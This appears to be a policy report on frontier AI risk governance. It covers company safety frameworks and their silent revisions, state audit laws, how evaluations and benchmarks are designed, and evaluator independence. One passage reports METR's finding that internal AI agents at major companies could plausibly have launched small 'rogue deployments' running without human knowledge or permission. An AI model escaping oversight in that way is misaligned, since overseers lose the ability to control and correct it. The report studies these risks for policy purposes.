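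Anthropic had the highest score, 34%, and Cohere the lowest, 8%. The median was 18%. The researchers also calculated what an imaginary company would score if it matched the best of the twelve on every criterion, and the answer was 54%:

| Area | Best practice of all twelve combined | Median company |
|---|---|---|
| Risk governance | 75% | 20% |
| Risk treatment | 54% | 21% |
| Risk identification | 47% | 16% |
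| Risk analysis and evaluation | 39% | 17% |

The gap is largest for governance, perhaps because companies can copy audit committees from banks but can't copy tests for loss of control from another industry. Seven of the twelve frameworks scored zero on internal audit, and the median score for having an executive in charge of risk was also zero. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. Thresholds often used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without giving a way to measure them.

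Most of the frameworks use phrases such as "may consider" for major decisions, including whether to pause development. A prosecutor would struggle to prove that a company had broken a commitment when it only said it might consider acting. Several companies also measure their risk relative to their competitors', so they could all lower their standards together without violating their frameworks.

The researchers acknowledge that the frameworks may not reflect what companies do in practice, that the scores measure the presence of commitments more than their quality, and that scoring involves judgment. Siméon Campos, who co-wrote the study, also led the earlier paper that its benchmark came from, so the low scores partly reflect one organisation's view of good risk management. Aviation also had decades of accidents to learn from, while the oldest of these frameworks dates from 2023. Comparing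 AI companies with each other is more informative because it doesn't require them to match an airline. It shows that each company leaves out commitments that another has already made.

The study also shows that "industry-consensus best practices" may be a weak guide. A practice that only one company follows might be the best available, but it isn't a consensus. If companies take the phrase to mean what most of them already do, it will point them towards the median of 18% rather than the combined 54%. RAISE uses the phrase too, so New York's new office could help by explaining it in a regulation.

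### How the promises change

Under SB 53, a company that makes a "material modification" to its framework must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days. The law doesn't require the justification to be convincing, and it doesn't expressly stop a company from loosening a threshold shortly before releasing a model that would have crossed it. If the company published the change three weeks after the release, the attorney general would have to argue that the old text still applied on release day.

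In *Silent Revision* (2026), Louis Yiven Zhu of the Oxford Internet Institute examined how well companies explain such changes. Zhu collected the public versions of the same twelve companies' frameworks and, for the seven companies that had more than one version, traced 710 commitments through twelve revisions. Zhu counted a change as material if it affected, for example, when a commitment applied, how strongly it bound the company or what followed from a test result.

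Zhu then asked whether someone who read only the company's own announcement or changelog would learn of each change. On the strict measure, a change is "silent" unless the announcement or changelog shows which commitment, or at least what kind of commitment, changed and how. If a company says only that it "updated" its security commitments, without saying whether it tightened or loosened them, the change is silent on the strict measure but not on the lenient one.

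Companies published some account of eight revisions, which contained 392 material changes. These accounts omitted 64% of the changes by the strict measure and 30% by the lenient one.

| Type of change | Material changes | Silent on the strict measure |
|---|---|---|
| Commitment weakened, removed or moved elsewhere | 187 | 130 (70%) |
| Commitment strengthened | 54 | 28 (52%) |
| Commitment added | 151 | 94 (62%) |

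An earlier version of Google DeepMind's framework defined one threshold partly as accelerating AI research to about twice its 2020–2024 rate. A later version refers only to "substantially accelerating from historical rates" and gives no number. The company's announcement described its capability levels as "sharpened". OpenAI had committed to continue giving outside researchers and governments access, but the next version of its framework left third-party evaluation to the company's discretion. This change was not among the twelve items in the changelog.

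Anthropic has the best record of showing its changes, but it also has one of the clearest failures. It is the only company that publishes redlines, which mark every edit in the text, and it has done so for five of its seven revisions. It didn't publish one for its largest revision, from version 2.2 to version 3.0, which contained 86 material changes. Of these, 58 counted as silent under the strict measure. Anthropic explained at length why it was loosening commitments that had applied regardless of what rivals did, but it didn't mention that it had dropped a promise to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards.

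xAI published no account of any of its four revisions. The latest, in June 2026, contained 44 material changes by Zhu's definition, and SB 53 had been in force since January. This doesn't prove that xAI broke the law. SB 53 doesn't define a "material modification", and it applies the term to the framework as a whole, while Zhu applied his test to single commitments.

The study found that 75% of the material changes to existing commitments weakened, removed or moved them. This figure leaves out 173 new commitments, including 57 that Meta added in one revision. If new commitments count as changes too, the share falls to about 48%, so the study doesn't show that frameworks are getting weaker overall.

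There is better evidence that companies announce strengthened commitments more readily than weakened ones. In seven of the eight revisions, changelogs left out weakened commitments more often than strengthened ones, although in some the difference was tiny. Zhu doesn't conclude that companies meant to hide anything, since the people who write a changelog may just be proud of what they added.

The main weakness of the study is its coding. A Claude model did the first pass, other Claude models checked it, and Zhu settled the disagreements. No other person coded the changes independently, and the models come from one of the companies under study. When different models coded a sample, the percentages moved by a few points and the main patterns stayed the same. But the models often disagreed about whether a company had announced a change fully or only partly, so the lenient figure of 30% is more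 reliable than the strict 64%. Counting by document section instead of by commitment lowers the share of silent changes to 49% on the strict measure and 20% on the lenient one.

Zhu proposes that companies should have to list every material change and whether it strengthens or weakens the commitment. A redline, which is a copy marked up to show the edits, would be enough. In the one redlined revision he traced, the redline showed all five material changes, while the accompanying changelogs omitted two. Companies could easily produce redlines because they edit the documents themselves. New York's new office might be able to require them without new legislation, since it can already add publication requirements that help transparency.

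Even with a list of changes, a company could move its promises to another document. Anthropic moved some of its commitments on security audits from its Responsible Scaling Policy to a separate Frontier Compliance Framework, whose promise to justify changes within 30 days closely follows the wording of SB 53. If a company keeps one document for its ambitions and another for its legal duties, the state may be able to enforce only the second, and a reader who knows only the first could overestimate what the company has bound itself to do.

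### Illinois's audits

From 2028, Illinois will require every large frontier developer to hire an outside auditor each year. Audit clauses had failed twice before, in California's SB 1047 and in the original version of New York's RAISE bill. The Illinois wording is similar to that of RAISE. Both require a developer to "annually retain a third party to perform an independent audit of compliance", and both require an assessment of the company's internal controls and the lead auditor's signature.

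The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* mainly requires the auditor to determine whether the company has "substantially complied" with the Act's section on frameworks. Among other things, the auditor must check whether the framework covers the required subjects, whether the company follows it and whether the company published the required reports about its models. The auditor's report must describe any material deviations and the reasons for them, and recommend improvements to the company's compliance procedures.

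Such an audit could reveal that a company doesn't run a test it claims to run, but it wouldn't necessarily reveal that a test is useless. If a company's framework requires stronger safeguards only when a model can design a new pathogen without any human help, the auditor can confirm that the company applies this threshold correctly. But the Act doesn't require the auditor to assess whether a prudent company would have set the threshold lower.

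An auditor needs "demonstrated competence", including experience of employing or contracting people with technical expertise in the safety of frontier models. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The Act doesn't define a financial interest, license auditors or require companies to change auditors after a number of years. The developer chooses and pays the auditor, so an auditor that wants to be hired again has some reason to be lenient. The report must name the people who worked on the audit and disclose their conflicts of interest. That much information isn't available about most members of JTC 21.

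Auditors get access to the materials they reasonably need, including unredacted versions of what the company publishes. The company can require them to work on its premises and can restrict note-taking and copying. It must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it. Illinois officials can request the report, but only in redacted form, while the original RAISE bill would have given New York's attorney general the full text. A company can redact only for certain reasons, such as trade secrets or security, and must describe and justify what it removed, but Illinois officials may not be able to check whether the justification is true.

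The Act requires audits to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", but it doesn't assign anyone to write criteria for frontier AI. In the United States, "generally accepted auditing standards" usually means the accounting profession's rules for financial audits. These rules cover how to plan an audit, gather evidence and stay independent, but not how to tell whether a company has searched hard enough for a dangerous capability.

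The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), which Miles Brundage founded after leaving OpenAI, proposed four "AI Assurance Levels" for audits in January 2026. The lowest resembles the limited outside testing that companies already arrange, and the highest would give enough confidence to support a treaty between countries that don't trust each other. Such a scale would help readers because two auditors can both find that a company complied even though one saw far more than the other. An Illinois audit report must describe the audit's methods and the information the auditor reviewed, so a reader could work out roughly where the audit falls on AVERI's scale.

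AVERI's levels have no legal force in Illinois, but they could gain some if auditors used them and courts treated them as best practice. The Frontier Model Forum could offer competing guidance, and auditors might also draw on the AI Office's work on outside evaluators' qualifications under the Code of Practice. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* points out that the delay until 2028 gives the field about a year and a half to build the expertise it needs. The first credible criteria to appear in that time will have an advantage because auditors will need something to cite in their first reports.

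Illinois also treats developers as complying with its Act to the extent that they meet federal requirements that its emergency management agency has designated. The agency must designate federal laws, regulations or guidance that are at least as strict on incident reporting and require substantially equivalent audits. Federal guidance that met both conditions could therefore gain legal force in Illinois without an act of Congress. California has a similar clause, but it covers only incident reporting.

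## Evaluations and who designs the tests

A company that promises stronger safeguards once a model can help a novice make a chemical weapon needs a way to find out whether the model can. Laws and company frameworks mostly leave that question to whoever designs the tests. An Illinois auditor will be able to check whether a company ran the tests it promised, but the test results will depend on choices the designers made before the audit.

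### From a danger to a score

Suppose a government institute wants to know whether AI models can help criminals break into a hospital's computers. It first has to choose which crime to test for, such as theft of patient records, ransomware or sabotage of equipment. It will probably start with the one its experts understand best or its ministers worry about most.

The designers then need tasks they can run hundreds of times, which rules out a real hospital. They might build a small simulated network with five known weaknesses and hide a string of text on the last machine, so that finding the text shows a model has broken in. This is safe and repeatable, but a simulated network has no staff who might notice an intruder, so the test could make an attack look easier than it is.

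The scoring rule can matter as much as the tasks. If a model finds the text in 20% of its attempts, it scores 20% when the designers report the average. If they count the task as solved when any of ten independent attempts succeeds, the model has an 89% chance of passing. Both rules are defensible. The average is more relevant to an attacker who gets locked out after one failure and so needs a reliable tool, and the second rule to an attacker who can keep trying until one attempt works.

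Somebody also has to decide which score should trigger stronger safeguards. That decision depends on how much risk people are willing to accept, so more testing can't settle it.

Finally, the institute needs access to the model, ideally to a version with reduced safeguards, which only the developer can provide. A low score on the public version may just mean that the model refused the task.

Once the institute has published scores for ten models, the developer of an eleventh has a good reason to use the same test, because a score on a new test can't be compared with the published ones. This makes early choices hard to undo. If the institute later adds guards to its simulated network, it will have to retest all ten models to compare them with new ones.

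### Construct validity

A test has construct validity if it measures the ability its designers say it measures. The term comes from psychology, where researchers can't observe something like anxiety directly and have to infer it from answers to a questionnaire. A model that answers 90% of the questions in a virology exam correctly might still be unable to help someone grow a virus, because laboratory work also takes practical skills that the exam may not cover.

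Agents make the problem worse because they act in many steps. In the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026), Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who studies agent evaluations, gave the example of an agent booking a flight. Earlier methods checked only whether the agent had booked the right flight, so they would miss a serious mistake along the way. He said there was still no standard process for testing how safely agents act in the real world.

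Reviews of existing benchmarks (standardised tests for AI models) suggest that weak validity is common:

| Review | Sample | Main findings |
|---|---|---|
| Andrew Bean and colleagues, *Measuring what Matters* (2025) | 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences | About half set out to measure abstract qualities such as reasoning or harmlessness without defining them clearly; 16% used statistical tests to compare models |
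| Yuxuan Zhu and colleagues, *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) | Ten benchmarks for agents | Flaws in tasks or scoring can misstate an agent's performance by up to 100% in relative terms |
| Mubashara Akhtar and colleagues, *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026) | 60 benchmarks that major developers use in technical reports | Nearly half were saturated, meaning that they no longer separated the best models; expert-written tests lasted longer than crowdsourced ones |

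The second review found that an agent that did nothing passed 38% of the airline tasks in a test of customer-service agents. Some of these tasks involve requests that the rules forbid, so the agent passes by changing nothing.

These reviews mostly cover academic benchmarks, and a government's test of whether a model can help with weapons may be better or worse. But the missing statistics matter for any test. If a model gets 67% on 600 questions, the margin of error is about four percentage points either way, so a rival with 65% may be just as good.

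NIST has begun to write guidance on evaluations. Its January 2026 draft, *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models*, recommends that evaluators state what they want to learn before they choose a benchmark, and covers how to run the test and report the results. A companion report on statistics distinguishes a model's accuracy on a fixed list of questions from its accuracy on the much larger set of questions the list represents. The guidance is voluntary and lets evaluators decide which dangers to test for. It could still gain authority through the state laws that require companies to explain how they take account of national standards.

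### METR's time horizon

METR's time horizon expresses a model's ability in units that anyone can understand. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person needs for it, at which the model succeeds half the time. METR times people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and estimates the time where it has no measurement. It then runs the model on the same tasks and fits a curve to the results. One way to write the curve is

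p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

where p is the model's chance of success, t is the time a person needs, h is the 50% time horizon and k sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. For a model with a horizon of one hour and k equal to 1, the curve gives these values:

| Time a person needs | Model's chance of success |
|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 80% |
| 30 minutes | 67% |
| 1 hour | 50% |
| 2 hours | 33% |
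| 4 hours | 20% |

The same model has an 80% time horizon of only 15 minutes. METR publishes both figures, and the 50% one usually makes the headlines, but a company that wants to hand work to an agent without checking it would care more about the 80% one. The hour refers to how long a person would take, and the model might need three minutes. Poleg also cautions in *The Task Horizon* that the benchmark measures performance on METR's tasks, not the length of every real job an AI system can do.

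METR's first paper on the measure, in March 2025, reported that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Others soon adopted the measure. OpenAI's August 2025 safety report on GPT-5 included METR's estimate of a little over two hours for the model, and the International AI Safety Report uses the measure to show policymakers how fast agents are improving. The UK AI Security Institute has applied the same idea to hacking, and reported in December 2025 that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling roughly every eight months. The institute's use of the unit in its own tests is better evidence of influence than a citation.

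One weakness is that the estimates depend on which people are timed. METR's paper found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix problems in a piece of software as its maintainers did. Timing the maintainers instead could shrink a one-hour horizon to 12 minutes or less. The horizon would still double at the same rate if the ratio between the two groups' times were the same for tasks of every length, which may be why people cite the trend with more confidence than any single estimate.

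The choice of tasks also matters. *METR Time Horizons*, an essay that calls the measure the best single benchmark available, puts the more recent pace at one doubling every three and a half months, or about tenfold a year. The essay raises the concern that this could be an artefact, because the measure covers only coding and AI companies concentrate on coding. As a check, it turns to the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, and finds that progress there also became roughly twice as fast in early 2024. METR's choice of tasks is therefore probably not the only cause of the acceleration. But neither measure shows that agents are improving as fast at, say, nursing or running a warehouse.

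Long tasks are now METR's main difficulty. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), released in January, increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228 and the number that take a person eight hours or more from 14 to 31. Estimates for some models changed, mainly because of the new tasks and random noise. The larger set gave tighter estimates for recent models, but METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described it as nearly saturated.

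Saturation makes the estimates imprecise because a model that solves most of the longest tasks leaves little data on where its success curve crosses 50%. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model from early 2026. The essay counts 19 software tasks that would take people more than eight hours, of which Opus 4.6 solved 14 at least some of the time and four reliably. Several of the human times for such long tasks are educated guesses, which adds to the uncertainty.

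According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, version 1.1 is still current, and METR may measure a model late or skip it because of limited capacity. The newest point on Poleg's chart of METR's record-setting results dates from April 2026. The time horizon therefore remains a common reference for how far agents had come by spring 2026, but it is poorly suited to ranking models released since. METR needs tasks that take people weeks, and paying experts to do them even once is expensive.

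### DualChem and the meaning of "dual-use"

In October 2026, Scale AI, a company that builds tests for governments and businesses, released a chemistry benchmark called DualChem. It was the first product of a February 2025 research agreement with CAISSI. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, Scale asked the government which areas of national security to start with, and the government chose chemistry. Scale contributed its experience in building tests.

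Dual-use knowledge can serve good or bad purposes. Earlier benchmarks concentrated on openly harmful requests, such as one for a nerve-agent recipe. DualChem instead uses realistic chemistry questions whose purpose is ambiguous. Madhu Sehwag, who led the research at Scale, gave the example of how to synthesise a protein, where the same process could yield a useful or harmful material. Experts selected 600 questions on molecular design, synthesis and the handling of chemical information, and evaluators with doctoral-level knowledge reviewed them.

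This choice is sensible if you expect a clever attacker to hide the purpose of each question, but it makes the category very wide. Most chemical processes could be misused in some setting, so somebody has to judge how severe the danger is in each case, and another panel of chemists might set a different threshold.

Scale ran about 30 frontier models on the benchmark and found three things:

- Models typically answered about half the questions correctly, and the best reached roughly 67%.
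- Their judgements of how dangerous a question was often differed from the experts' judgements.
- Models usually answered even when they had recognised a question as potentially dual-use. The researchers had expected more refusals where the risk was high and the benefit low, and found no such pattern.

The meaning of the last result depends on the definition. If most of the flagged questions are ordinary laboratory chemistry, a model should answer them. The lack of a link between risk and refusal is more worrying, since it suggests that models can't identify the requests they should refuse, though this finding depends on the experts' ratings of risk and benefit.

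Sehwag also said that the team wanted to study uplift, or how much a model adds to what a novice could do alone. Accuracy is only indirect evidence of uplift, because a model with 67% accuracy might help a novice a great deal or might mislead one who can't tell which answers are wrong. A direct test would give novices a task, let half of them use the model and compare the results.

Scale is keeping the questions private, as NIST does with the data for its own evaluation programme. Other chemists therefore can't check the questions or dispute the ratings. Akhtar and colleagues found that private test data did not, on average, make benchmarks last longer. They also found that expert-written tests do last longer, which is encouraging for DualChem.

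DualChem is too new to be a reference. Its best chance of becoming one is for CAISSI to use it when testing unreleased models. Max Fenkell, Scale's head of policy, said he hopes the arrangement will be a "blueprint" and that Scale could build similar tests in any field the government cares about. He said the government would still interpret the results and make the policy decisions.

### Inspect, and how shared tools spread a method

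The UK AI Security Institute has influenced testing by giving away software. In May 2024 it released Inspect, an open-source program for running evaluations. A test in Inspect has three main parts: a dataset of tasks, a "solver" that controls how the model works on them (for instance, with web search or a command line), and a "scorer" that marks the results. The institute also helps maintain a public collection of more than 100 ready-made tests.

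Each part contains decisions that a user can change but often won't. A small company that downloads a ready-made hacking test also gets someone else's choice of tasks, number of attempts and passing rule. Building its own test could take months. Once its engineers know Inspect, they will probably write their next test in the same format, which other Inspect users can easily run.

METR, a respected evaluator, already had a working system for running tests, called Vivaria, but switched to the shared tool Inspect with Time Horizon 1.1. METR attributes a relatively small share of the changes in its estimates to the new infrastructure.

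That finding suggests a limit to Inspect's influence. The software makes tests easier to exchange and repeat, but it can run a test of bias as readily as a test of bomb-making, so the person who writes the tasks still chooses which danger to test for. The ready-made collection of tests probably influences what people test more than the software does, because its tests are already available.

Governments have also tried to agree on testing methods with each other. Ten founding members, including the United States, Britain, Japan, Kenya and the EU, launched an international network of AI safety institutes in San Francisco in November 2024. In the first joint exercise, experts from the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested the same Meta model, partly to learn how to make their results comparable. In December 2025 the group renamed itself the International Network for Advanced AI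 Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator. The new name drops "safety" and describes a narrower task that governments can share even if they view AI risk differently.

*The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* proposed a larger role for the network in 2024, in which a group of like-minded governments would use it to set common standards for themselves. It argued that such a group would be well suited to product tests and safety thresholds because its members share values and a similar tolerance for risk. It rated the group high on speed and expertise but low on legitimacy, since most of the world would have no part in it. It also suggested that a version including China would be better suited to procedures such as incident response than to thresholds. The network has so far done more to compare measurements than to set limits.

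### The White House framework that nobody can read

Inspect spreads because anyone can copy it, but the US government's newest testing arrangement is partly secret. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), which gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the civilian cybersecurity agency CISA 60 days to create a classified way of measuring models' hacking abilities and a voluntary framework for developers. NIST has only a consulting role.

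Under the framework, developers can ask whether a model they are building counts as a "covered frontier model". They can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure, and can help choose those partners. The order counts the 30 days back from the release to partners, although some news reports count them back from the public release. The order also states that the section does not authorise compulsory licensing or clearance of new models.

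The public can see very little of how this works:

| Part of the process | Who decides | What the public can read |
|---|---|---|
| The danger | The President | The order, which limits the benchmark to advanced cyber capabilities |
| The tasks and scoring | The NSA and other agencies | Nothing, because the benchmarking process is classified |
| The threshold for a covered model | The NSA's director, after consulting other officials | Nothing; the agencies share assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate" |
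| Terms of access | The agencies, with developers | The general subjects that the terms must cover |
| Trusted partners | Developers and the government together | No criteria and no names |

There is a reasonable case for keeping the tasks secret, since a published hacking test could end up in training data and might reveal which weaknesses the NSA knows about. The case is weaker for keeping secret the terms on which companies take part. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) notes that the order classifies the benchmark and the threshold but not the framework.

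The NSA's double role is a separate problem. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside the agency can catch a mistake. The paper suggests that federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, assess the tests, since they already have secure facilities and don't depend on developers' money. It also suggests that NIST publish criteria for trusted partners. Both changes would allow the benchmark to stay classified. But the research centres depend on government contracts, so they would be more independent of the companies than of the NSA's parent department.

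A White House official said on 3 August that the framework had been complete by its deadline. Axios reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reports that officials went through the framework the next day with companies including Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. Forlini's sources also mention "a variety of smaller companies" at the meeting, but *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) relays a report by the news site Semafor that smaller and open-source developers were generally left out. Both accounts could be true if a few small firms attended and most were not invited.

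In September, 28 organisations from the left and the right asked the President to publish the White House AI framework. Their *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) accepts that security may justify withholding some parts. It argues that sharing the framework only with the largest companies could entrench their position, and that Congress needs to see it while writing its own rules.

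The non-profit Protect Democracy had already sued under the Freedom of Information Act for the framework, the names of participants and the legal basis for the process. Its *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026) describes the suit, filed on 1 September. The two sides reached an agreement that month, but the administration then declined to produce the key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

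In its refusal on 30 October, the government listed 30 records, 60 pages in all, and withheld every page. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) summarises the list. One record is a seven-page document dated 31 July, "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models". The government withheld it partly on national security grounds, although the official who spoke to Axios in August had implied that it was unclassified. Another 28 records are messages sent to AI companies between 25 June and 17 September that identify trusted partners cleared for early access to a covered model.

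Those messages are the best public evidence that the arrangement has practical effects. They show that officials were clearing partners five weeks before the framework was finished and continued afterwards, but not which tests the models took or whether any company changed or delayed a model because of a result.

Companies also had reason to cooperate before the framework existed. In June, Forlini writes, the government effectively took two Anthropic models off the market by placing them under export controls, then worked with the company on security before they became available again. It later worked closely with OpenAI before the release of GPT-5.6. Developers who saw this might well volunteer for a review, whatever the order says about licensing. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) suggests that Congress consider how the Anthropic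 episode affects companies' compliance, and warns that a voluntary scheme leaves gaps if major developers stay out or if the criteria for covered models are too narrow.

By early December 2026 the government had still not published the framework. The White House's AI accord is a separate voluntary pact under which six large companies agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

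Only the few companies that have read the framework can't avoid citing it, and they may have to plan a release around its 30-day period and its threshold. A small developer can't find out from public documents whether its next model would be covered. Without reading the framework, Illinois would also struggle to accept it in place of the state's own requirements.

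## Affiliation, independence and capture

An affiliation is a tie between a drafter and an organization with a stake in the text. Few people know enough about frontier models to write rules or tests for them, and many of those who do depend on AI companies, governments or a few donors for their salaries, their data or their next job. Critics can therefore find a suspicious tie behind almost any document in this field. But the ties work in different ways, and a rule that addresses one often does nothing about the others.

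### Five kinds of tie

| Tie | How it could affect a text | A rule that addresses it | What the rule misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employment | An engineer proposes wording that her employer already satisfies | Members of the EU's Scientific Panel must be independent of AI providers | Jobs before they apply and after they leave |
| Funding | A research group avoids a conclusion that would upset a donor | METR takes no money from AI companies | Free use of models, and donors with views of their own |
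| Access to models | An evaluator softens a finding in the hope of another invitation | A contract can deny the company a veto over the report | The company can refuse to take part next time |
| Career movement | A drafter goes easy on a company where she would like to work | Authors disclose their new employers | Job talks that are still under way |
| Shared intellectual community | Drafters pick the same dangers because they have read the same papers | An open consultation brings in outsiders | The drafters still decide which comments to accept |

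Employment is the easiest tie to regulate because people usually know who employs them. The European Commission (2025) required candidates for the Scientific Panel to show independence from any provider of AI systems or general-purpose models, when they applied and throughout their term.

Funding can be harder to trace, and one organisation can have several kinds at once. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists about $48 million since 2022 from the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), which is more than 90% of the donations whose amounts Epoch gives. Epoch has also worked with or for OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI, Anthropic, METR and the EU's AI Office, and it invests some of its money in AI and semiconductor stocks, all of which readers can check.

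The prospect of working for an AI company can affect evaluators' independence even if they never change jobs. In *ElizabethBarnes's quick takes*, Barnes, who founded METR, explains that it has to compete with frontier companies for staff. Many of METR's researchers could therefore plausibly work for a company they assess. That might make some of them cautious, though people who have turned down a company's salary may also care more than most about their independence.

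No independence test deals well with experts who belong to the same intellectual community. METR describes humanity losing control of very capable AI as a real possibility, and the AI Office pays METR for technical help in assessing that risk. A reader who finds the danger far-fetched might consider METR biased, but a sincere belief isn't a conflict of interest. A test that excluded everyone with strong views about AI risk would exclude most experts.

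### How the independence tests compare

| Who must pass | What the test rules out | What it permits | What the public can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chairs of the Code of Practice | Any financial or other interest that could affect their independence | Unpaid drafting alongside another job | Declarations of interest, if the AI Office publishes them |
| Illinois auditors | A financial interest in the developer, or the developer's in them; fees that depend on the result | Ordinary fees | Auditors' names and conflicts, in a report that the developer may redact |
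| Apollo Research | Fees that depend on the result; other grants or investments from companies it evaluates | Fees at market rates | Its general rules |
| METR | Money from AI companies; donations from frontier companies' employees | Free use of models | Conflicts it couldn't remove, which it promises to list in its reports |

The chairs' test is the broadest and vaguest. The European AI Office's *Call for Expression of Interest* (2024) told applicants to declare any direct or indirect interest, but left the AI Office to decide whether, for example, an old research grant from Google would disqualify them. The AI Office didn't pay the chairs, so most presumably needed a salary from elsewhere, and an employer can have interests that its employee doesn't.

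The Illinois test is easier to apply because it covers only money, but it may still exclude many people. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) expects few qualified auditors at first, because traditional auditors may not understand AI safety and AI safety researchers may lack audit experience or the independence the law requires.

Apollo Research and METR set their own rules on conflicts of interest. According to Apollo's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), staff with a financial interest in a company don't take part in its evaluation. METR relies more on disclosure, which lets readers judge conflicts for themselves. But METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality that cover its funding and relationships with companies as well as technical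 secrets, and outsiders can't tell how much is withheld at the higher levels.

Evaluators also help write the rules on their own independence. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) mentions that its staff contributed to AEF-1, a standard on the independence, access and transparency of outside evaluations. The European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026), for an AI Office workshop on who may evaluate models under the Code, sought people with a record of running such evaluations or writing about them. Evaluators know the work best, but they also have a reason to prefer criteria they already meet.

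### An evaluator that needs permission

METR began with little power over the companies it worked with. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* quotes METR's warning that it should not be considered to have "audited" GPT-4 or Claude, because its early work on them consisted of informal pilots.

By 2026 METR had better terms. In February and March it studied how AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI might escape human control. Each company gave it access to its most capable internal models and to non-public information about how it monitored them. The companies had no right to approve the public report, whereas some earlier agreements had required METR to submit its evaluations for approval. They did have other rights:

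- Any company could leave without public notice until it had approved the use of its information.
- Companies could redact or anonymise their non-public information, and METR mentioned a redaction only if it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions.
- They received a draft a week before publication, and METR made small edits in response to their comments.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) acknowledges that METR needed good relations with companies, and that this affected these terms and some of its later decisions. METR contested relatively few redactions. It left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and tried not to invite comparisons between the companies.

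This is unusually good evidence that a tie affected a text, because it comes from the author, who had good reason to stay quiet. But the effect seems limited. METR stands by its conclusions, and the main one was unflattering. It found that the companies' internal agents could plausibly have started small "rogue deployments" (groups of agents running without human knowledge or permission), though they couldn't have made them very hard to shut down. The silent exit is more troubling, because readers would never know if a fifth company had joined and then left.

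METR would probably pass the Illinois test. Free use of models is worth a lot of money to an evaluator, but it doesn't give METR a stake in the developer. METR has also helped companies write their safety frameworks. If it audited a company's compliance with a framework it had advised on, it would partly be checking its own work. Accountants call this a self-review threat, and the Illinois Act doesn't expressly forbid it.

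Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that frontier companies pay into a common fund for outside assessments, with the Frontier Model Forum bringing the first contributors together. An evaluator would then depend less on any single client. But the Forum is the companies' own association, and each company would still control access to its models. The fund wouldn't solve METR's problem, because METR already operates without company fees but still relies on companies for access.

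### A benchmark that a contestant paid for

FrontierMath is a set of very difficult mathematics problems that Epoch AI announced in November 2024. Leading models solved fewer than 2% of them. In December, OpenAI revealed that its new model o3 had scored just over 25%. The public learned only then that OpenAI had funded the benchmark (Fortune, 2025).

OpenAI commissioned and owned 300 problems in Epoch AI's FrontierMath benchmark. According to Epoch's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI could see all the problems and solutions except the solutions to a "holdout" set of 50. Epoch could test any company's model and publish the result, but needed OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else.

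An Epoch contractor complained online that mathematicians had contributed without knowing about OpenAI's role. Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch's associate director, apologised and said the contract had prevented earlier disclosure. Epoch later said the contract barred it from naming OpenAI publicly without permission, but that it could have told the mathematicians an AI company was sponsoring their work.

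In its reply under *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, Epoch mentions a "verbal agreement" that OpenAI would not train its models on the problems, and points to the holdout set as a safeguard. But Epoch describes that set in its clarification as still being finalised, so the safeguard wasn't complete when OpenAI announced o3's score.

Even a finished holdout of 50 problems could miss a small unfair advantage, though it would expose a model that had memorised the answers. If a model solves 25% of the problems whose answers its developer has, chance alone could easily move its score on 50 others of equal difficulty by 12 percentage points in either direction.

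None of this shows that OpenAI trained on the answers. But sole access could have helped it in subtler ways, for example by showing its researchers which kinds of problem their model did worst on. Epoch concedes in *What is Epoch* that the arrangement has reduced confidence in OpenAI's results on the benchmark. Epoch has promised to own its future benchmarks and to give companies equal access.

The Illinois rule on fees would not have covered this conflict, because OpenAI paid for a piece of work and there is no sign that the payment depended on any model's score. The conflict arose from who owned the problems and who could see the answers. The chairs' broader test would probably have applied, since it covers non-financial interests too. Disclosing the conflict before the score came out would have helped.

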